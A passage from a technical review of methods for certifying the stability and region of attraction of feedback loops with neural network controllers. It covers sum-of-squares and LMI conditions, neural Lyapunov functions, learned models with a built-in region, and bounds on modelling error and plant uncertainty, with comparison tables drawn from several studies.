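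The disadvantage is the size of the matrix W, which needs (N+d)!/(N!d!) rows for a polynomial of degree 2d in N variables. For 2 states and 64 neurons at two successive steps, N is 132, so a full condition of degree 4 needs 8,911 rows, compared with 66 for the main LMI with sector limits. Korda reports examples with up to 50 states, several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers, so these must use a lower degree or leave out many terms.

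Raising the degree may never settle the question. Korda proved that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU network as its controller, whether the loop is globally stable. The proof builds a saturation from two ReLUs,

sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1,

and then applies an older result on linear systems with saturation. It follows that no formula can tell a user in advance what degree will be enough.

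Detailleur and colleagues have since extended the method to recurrent equilibrium networks and to smooth activation functions that resemble tanh but have an exact polynomial description. They also search for V and the region together. This joint search is not convex, so they start from a small ellipsoid for the linearised loop and alternate between two SDPs, neither of which can shrink the region. They tested this on a plant with two states, one of them the x₂ above, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The network imitates model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The final region had a smaller area than the set of states for which the original controller's optimisation problem has a solution, but extended beyond that set in places.

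Their results also show why a final check is necessary. The coefficient matrices they print for V in one example and for the region in the other have a zero in the first diagonal position and small non-zero entries beside it, so neither matrix is positive semidefinite. Both polynomials are therefore slightly negative very close to the equilibrium. The errors are at most about 10⁻⁵, so removing the linear terms and rechecking the inequalities would probably repair the certificates.

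### Neural Lyapunov functions

V can also be a neural network. Training adjusts V until it decreases at many sampled states, and a separate program then checks the states in between. A branch-and-bound program divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the change in V over each box. If the bound is not negative, the program splits the box and tries again. Alternatively, a satisfiability solver searches for a state where V does not decrease, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

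This approach is the most flexible. V can fit a region of almost any shape, and the plant need not be linear or polynomial. A failed check can also return a specific state to add to the training data, which an infeasible LMI does not provide.

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Dividing each state's range into 100 intervals gives 10,000 boxes for two states and 10¹² for six. The check is also difficult near the equilibrium, where the decrease in V approaches zero, so a small neighbourhood there may need a separate proof. A regional LMI would be suitable for this. Harting and colleagues add that solvers certify only a more conservative region than the one training produced.

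### A learned model with a known region

Harting and colleagues avoid the check by building the region into the model. They train a neural differential equation together with a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. A final layer changes the part of dx/dt that points along the gradient of V, so that

dV/dt = −ω|∇V|(1 − V²),

where ω is another learned function, positive away from the equilibrium. V falls where it is below 1 and stays constant where it equals 1. The model's region of attraction is therefore exactly the set V < 1. With one state, V = x² and ω = |x|, the model is dx/dt = −x(1 − x⁴), which converges to zero from |x| < 1 and from nowhere else. With more states, the motion along the level sets of V remains free to fit the data.

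They compared the learned regions with those from a degree-6 sum-of-squares polynomial on three two-state systems. The table gives the share of the true region that each method found, calculated from their reported scores, and the share of each estimate that lies inside the true region.

| System | Learned: found | Correct | Sum of squares: found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 97% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
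| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 3 | 94% | 99.3% | 51% | 100% |
| Two-generator power system | 94% | 96.7% | 11% | 100% |

The learned regions are much larger, but the two methods' certificates apply to different systems. The polynomial method used the true equations (a Taylor approximation for the power system), while the learned model was trained only on trajectories. The learned region is exact for the model, but 3.3 percent of the sampled states in the power-system estimate do not converge in the true system.

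Neither Harting and colleagues nor Detailleur and colleagues report solve times, so their results do not show how much extra computation it takes to certify a larger region.

### From the model to the plant

A certificate for a learned model covers the real plant only if there is a bound on the difference between them. Suppose the plant's next state equals the model's prediction plus an error e, and that |e| ≤ ρ|Δx| throughout the region, where Δx is the distance from the equilibrium. This bound is a quadratic inequality, so it can enter the LMI in the same way as a neuron, with its own multiplier τ ≥ 0:

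V(t) − V(t+1) − 2(Δw − aΔv)'Λ(bΔv − Δw) − τ(ρ²|Δx|² − |e|²) > 0.

The condition must hold for every Δx, Δw and e. V(t+1) now refers to the plant, so it contains e, and the matrix gains one row per state.

In the one-state loop with the factor 1.2, an error of up to 10 percent of the state (ρ = 0.1) reduces the largest certifiable region from |x| < 5.00 to |x| < 3.32. This loss is unavoidable, because the plant with e = 0.1x diverges when it starts just outside the smaller region.

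Often the error does not vanish at the equilibrium and is only known to satisfy a constant bound, |e| ≤ ε. The state then settles near the equilibrium rather than at it. A large region also tolerates less error than a small one. If |x| ≤ 4, the model's next state can be as large as 3.80, so an error above 0.20 could push the plant out of the region. If |x| ≤ 2, the next state is at most 1.44, which leaves room for an error of 0.56.

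Yin and colleagues included the error in this way, and also allowed errors with memory, for which the quadratic inequality has to hold only when summed from the start to every later time. For the car, the unmodelled actuator dynamics could add a signal up to 10 percent of the size of the steering command. For the pendulum, they treated the known difference between θ and sin θ as an error, which let them analyse a nonlinear plant with a linear model.

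If the plant's matrices are uncertain, each entry may have its own range. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) gives two kinds of test for this case. The more accurate test imposes the LMI at every combination of the entries' extreme values, and the number of combinations doubles with each uncertain entry. The faster test replaces each product of an uncertain entry and P with an upper bound, so a single LMI covers all combinations. The paper compares the two on simulated carts joined by springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping each uncertain by 5 percent.

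| Carts | States | All combinations: time | Volume | Single LMI: time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 s | 0.531 | 0.098 s | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.15 s | 288.9 | 0.142 s | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 673 s | 2,051 | 0.169 s | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | over 3 hours | – | 0.320 s | 22,473 |

With three carts, the faster test took 0.17 seconds instead of 11 minutes and certified a region less than 1 percent smaller.

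Zhang and Xu also reused the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues, but they cut the pendulum's friction to a tenth, made its length uncertain by 1 cm, and replaced sin θ with θ. Their uncertainty range covers the error from that replacement only up to about 0.34 radians, and only if the length is exactly 0.5 m. At larger angles, the certificate applies to the linear model but not to a real pendulum.

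For a plant known only from data, the bound on the model's error is the hardest part to obtain. Measurements give the error only at sampled states, so bounding it between them requires a limit on how quickly it can change. If the largest measured error is 0.01, no state is further than 0.1 from a sample, and the error has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the guaranteed bound is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, almost all of it due to the gaps between samples. An LMI can bound the model's contribution to the Lipschitz constant, but a bound on the plant's contribution has to come from physics or an assumption.

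La Bella and colleagues did not bound the error of their acidity model, which had a fit of 73 percent on validation data. They argue correctly that a stable equilibrium tolerates some error and that their conditions cover every activation function within the limits, but neither point shows that the actual error is small enough. The controllers worked on the full simulation of the process, which is evidence for the design but not a proof.

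None of these studies tested a certified controller on hardware, and the spacecraft docking study was also a simulation. A useful trial would have to measure the modelling error across the certified region as well as whether trajectories converge, because they would probably also converge under a well-trained controller without a certificate.
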